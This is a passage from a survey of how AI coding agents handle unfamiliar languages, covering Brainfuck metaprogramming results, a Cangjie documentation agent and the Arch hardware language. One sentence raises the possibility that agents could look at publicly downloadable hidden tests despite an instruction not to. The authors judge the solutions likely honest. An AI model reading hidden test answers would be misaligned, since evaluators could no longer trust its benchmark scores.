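|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
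| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The six agents score within seven points of each other on ordinary Python bugs but up to 88 points apart here. In two more sessions for each agent and language, the counts differed by at most two problems.

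Both studies tested GPT-5.4 xhigh, which solved no Whitespace problems in the earlier study and 80 in the later one. Interpreter feedback alone can't explain this gain, because the earlier study had also allowed five rounds of it. In the later study, the agents could also run the interpreter without limit, submit three times, reuse earlier work and run programs in other languages. Kimi K2.5 had the same advantages but solved at most five problems in any language except Whitespace.

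### Python programs that write Brainfuck

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. A full stop prints the cell as a character, and a comma reads a character. The commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero. The language has no names for cells and no numerals, so the simplest way to put 40 in an empty cell is to write 40 plus signs.

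The strongest agents mostly avoided writing long Brainfuck programs themselves. Instead, they wrote Python programs whose output was the Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming. Here is a small example of the idea:

```python
cell = {"sum": 0, "x": 1, "y": 2}    # names for three cells
code, here = "", 0

def write(text):
    global code
    code += text

def go(name):                        # moves the pointer to a cell
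    global here
    step = cell[name] - here
    write(">" * step + "<" * -step)
    here = cell[name]

def move(source, target):            # adds source to target, empties source
    go(source); write("[-")
    go(target); write("+")
    go(source); write("]")

go("x"); write("+" * 40)
go("y"); write("+" * 25)
move("x", "sum")
move("y", "sum")
go("sum"); write(".")
print(code)
```

The output is 86 characters of Brainfuck, ending in `<[-<+>]>[-<<+>>]<<.`. This program adds 40 and 25 and prints character number 65, the letter A. Python keeps track of the pointer, so the programmer only has to think about `x`, `y` and `sum`. Adding another cell between `x` and `y` later would mean changing one line of Python, whereas in handwritten Brainfuck the programmer would have to correct every group of arrows that crosses the new cell.

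Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, in at most 115 bytes each. The fourth problem was to add two integers, which is difficult in Brainfuck because the numbers arrive as text, may be negative and may not fit in one cell. Its first attempt, a 1,884-byte program, failed. Opus then built a Python library that stores each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed all six tests. Opus used the library for the rest of the session. Sharma and colleagues describe the failed program as handwritten, but transcript excerpts in their appendix suggest that a simpler Python generator produced it.

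GPT-5.4 xhigh built a similar library, with named cells and functions for copying and arithmetic. For Whitespace, Opus wrote a code generator before starting the first problem, because ordinary text editing easily corrupts the language's invisible characters.

### Direct writing, advice and a ready-made library

To test whether metaprogramming caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27 solved problems and GPT-5.4 xhigh from 79 to 29. Both agents' scores dropped sharply in Befunge-98 too. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust generators, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

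To enforce the rule in the direct-writing test, the researchers took away the agents' command line, which the agents could also have used for other purposes, such as scripts that run many tests at once. Part of the drop may come from losing these other uses. Even so, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 Brainfuck problems under these restrictions, compared with five at best in the earlier study, so more runs, more submissions and saved files probably helped considerably, and generators helped even more.

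The researchers then tried to teach the technique to three weaker agents. In one version, the prompt contained written advice based on Opus's work, such as treating Python as a compiler, naming the cells and storing numbers as decimal digits. In the other, the agents also received a library of working Python code, with functions for arranging cells, decimal arithmetic and printing, and a small Befunge-98 simulator. The library contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

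| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice changed the scores by at most four problems. The library raised Sonnet 4.6 to Opus's level in Brainfuck and above it in Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini therefore seem to have lacked the ability to build and debug the generator, rather than the idea of using one. But the library also supplied much of the solution, since reading, adding and printing numbers is the hardest part of many of these simple problems. Haiku 4.5 couldn't make use of the library.

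More attempts didn't make up for a weaker model either. Raising the limit on interpreter runs per problem from three to unlimited improved Opus's results in both languages and Sonnet's only in Befunge-98, while Haiku stayed near zero. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much generated text as Sonnet, probably because later problems need little new code once a model has a working library.

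The languages may not have been entirely unfamiliar, since Brainfuck is well known among programmers and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it the strongest models saw in training. The hidden tests also come from a dataset that anyone can download, so their secrecy depends partly on the agents obeying an instruction not to look at them. The printed code contains general arithmetic routines instead of stored answers, which suggests that the solutions are honest.

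### Documentation and a compiler in Cangjie

Cangjie is closer to the kind of language a company might use. Huawei released this general-purpose language in June 2024, and little public code exists for it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* and added 165 Java translation tasks and 32 bug-fixing tasks.

The agent can browse the manual's table of contents, open a section, search by meaning, and look up a type. It can also run pieces of code and submit a solution to a set of public tests. It stops when the solution passes or after 15 turns, and the score comes from a separate set of private tests. The table compares the agent with the same models without help and with a method that searches the manual up to five times before writing a single answer.

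| Model | New code: no help | Repeated search | Agent | Java translation: no help | Repeated search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 41.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% | 33.9% | 57.6% | 76.4% |

Documentation helped far more here than it had with Gleam and MoonBit. The models were newer, and HumanEval problems are easier than the hard tasks in that study. Either difference could explain this. Claude's 45.2% without help also suggests that it had learned some Cangjie in training.

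For Qwen3-Max, removing the tools for running and submitting code lowered the agent's score on new code from 73.6% to 53.6%, about the same score as repeated search. Removing only the search tool also lowered it to 53.6%, so neither the manual nor the compiler could make up for the loss of the other. The comparison with repeated search somewhat favors the agent, because the agent could revise its program until the public tests passed, while repeated search gave only one answer.

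Shen and colleagues conclude that learning at the time of use works better than fine-tuning. A Cangjie model trained on the available code solved only 34.8% of the new-code tasks. But it was based on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder, far smaller than the models in the table, so its low score is weak evidence about fine-tuning as a method. A company that must run a small model on its own computers also can't assume that the agent approach would work.

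The most useful kind of help seems to depend on how well the model already knows the language. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026), from a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, compared four techniques: retrieving relevant text, organising the work among agents, letting the model call tools, and returning feedback on its answers. Tool calling was especially effective in low-resource languages and helped less in high-resource ones, which gained more from agents and retrieval. The categories overlap, however. The Cangjie agent searches a manual, calls tools and receives feedback, so its results can't confirm or contradict this ranking.

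### Arch, a hardware language with no corpus

The previous studies used existing languages, but *Arch* (Zhao, 2026) presents a new one that Zhao designed for AI models to write. The language, Arch, describes circuits at the register-transfer level, and its compiler turns them into SystemVerilog, so ordinary chip-design tools can process the result. Nobody had published any Arch code for a model to learn from. Zhao intends a model to need only a reference card of about 400 lines, a short description of the circuit and the compiler's messages.

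Several features are meant to make the language easy to learn from such a card. Every construct lists its parameters first, then its connections, then its body. Each block's ending repeats its kind and name, as in `end module Alu`, so a misplaced ending produces a clear error. A model can write `todo!` for a part it is unsure of, and the compiler still checks the rest.

The compiler also rejects mistakes that Verilog permits. An example is this Verilog block, which is supposed to pass `data` on when `enable` is 1:

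```verilog
always @(*) begin
    if (enable)
        out = data;
end
```

The code doesn't specify what `out` should be when `enable` is 0, so in Verilog `out` keeps its old value, and the synthesis tool adds a storage element (a latch) that the designer probably didn't want. In Arch, the missing case is a compile error. Arch also rejects connections between signals of different widths, and it rejects signals that cross between parts of a chip with different clocks unless the proper circuit connects them. According to Zhao, these checks take milliseconds, so a model can correct such errors without running a simulation.

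Arch designs passed 441 of 443 tasks from VerilogEval and CVDP, and Zhao attributes the two failures to faulty test files. The total leaves out 15 CVDP tasks that involve repairing, preserving or optimising existing code. This result doesn't show how well a model writes Arch from a reference card, because the paper doesn't name a model that wrote the designs and Zhao made changes during the tests. After an earlier count in which 133 of 191 CVDP designs passed, Zhao went through the failures one by one, fixing the designs, the compiler or the language.

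There was also no comparison with the same author working in Verilog under the same conditions. ChipArc also reached a high score on CVDP after many corrections while writing plain Verilog, so such a score doesn't require a new language. The CktLean experiment gives a better estimate of the disadvantage of using a new hardware language. A strict compiler made up for much, but not all, of GPT-5.6-sol's unfamiliarity with the language.

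### From toy languages to industrial ones

The Brainfuck results show that a familiar language can replace missing training data, but the conditions were favorable. The interpreter gave exact results quickly, and a strong agent could build the generator. The problems were also simple to solve in Python, so the agent could easily find out what a correct program should print. An engineer who asks for a bus controller usually can't supply the correct output for every clock tick, and checking a large chip can take hours.

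Sharma and colleagues present the strange languages as stand-ins for private languages, configuration formats and company tools. In both cases, an agent has to learn unfamiliar rules from a description and from experiments. But Brainfuck has only eight commands, and its whole definition fits in a prompt. It is hard because of the long, error-prone bookkeeping, which a Python program can do. A company's language may have hundreds of functions, each with its own rules, and writing a program to generate the code doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which function to call. GPT-4 had this problem with NVIDIA's internal chip-design tool, even though the scripts were in Python.

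Industrial languages are easier in other ways, because they are designed for people to use and often resemble a well-known language, as MoonBit resembles Rust. An agent that solves four Brainfuck problems out of 80 may therefore do much better in a private industrial language. The near-perfect scores are also hard to generalize from, because the tasks were short exercises and nobody had to maintain the resulting programs. A 24,500-byte program that adds two numbers passes the tests, but an equally wasteful circuit would take up space on every chip.

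Engineers can generate circuits from Python with tools such as PyRTL and Amaranth, but strong models seldom need this to write valid Verilog. Their remaining errors mostly concern what the circuit should do. A program can still help by taking over a step that the model does badly. In *LLM4RTL*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote Python tools that turn waveforms and Karnaugh maps into logic formulas and add the formulas to the prompt. Without further training, the tools raised their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on VerilogEval from 52.8% to 60.0%. On five of the hardest circuits, the model went from 0 to 20 correct answers in 20 attempts. Regenerating answers that had syntax errors added less than a percentage point.
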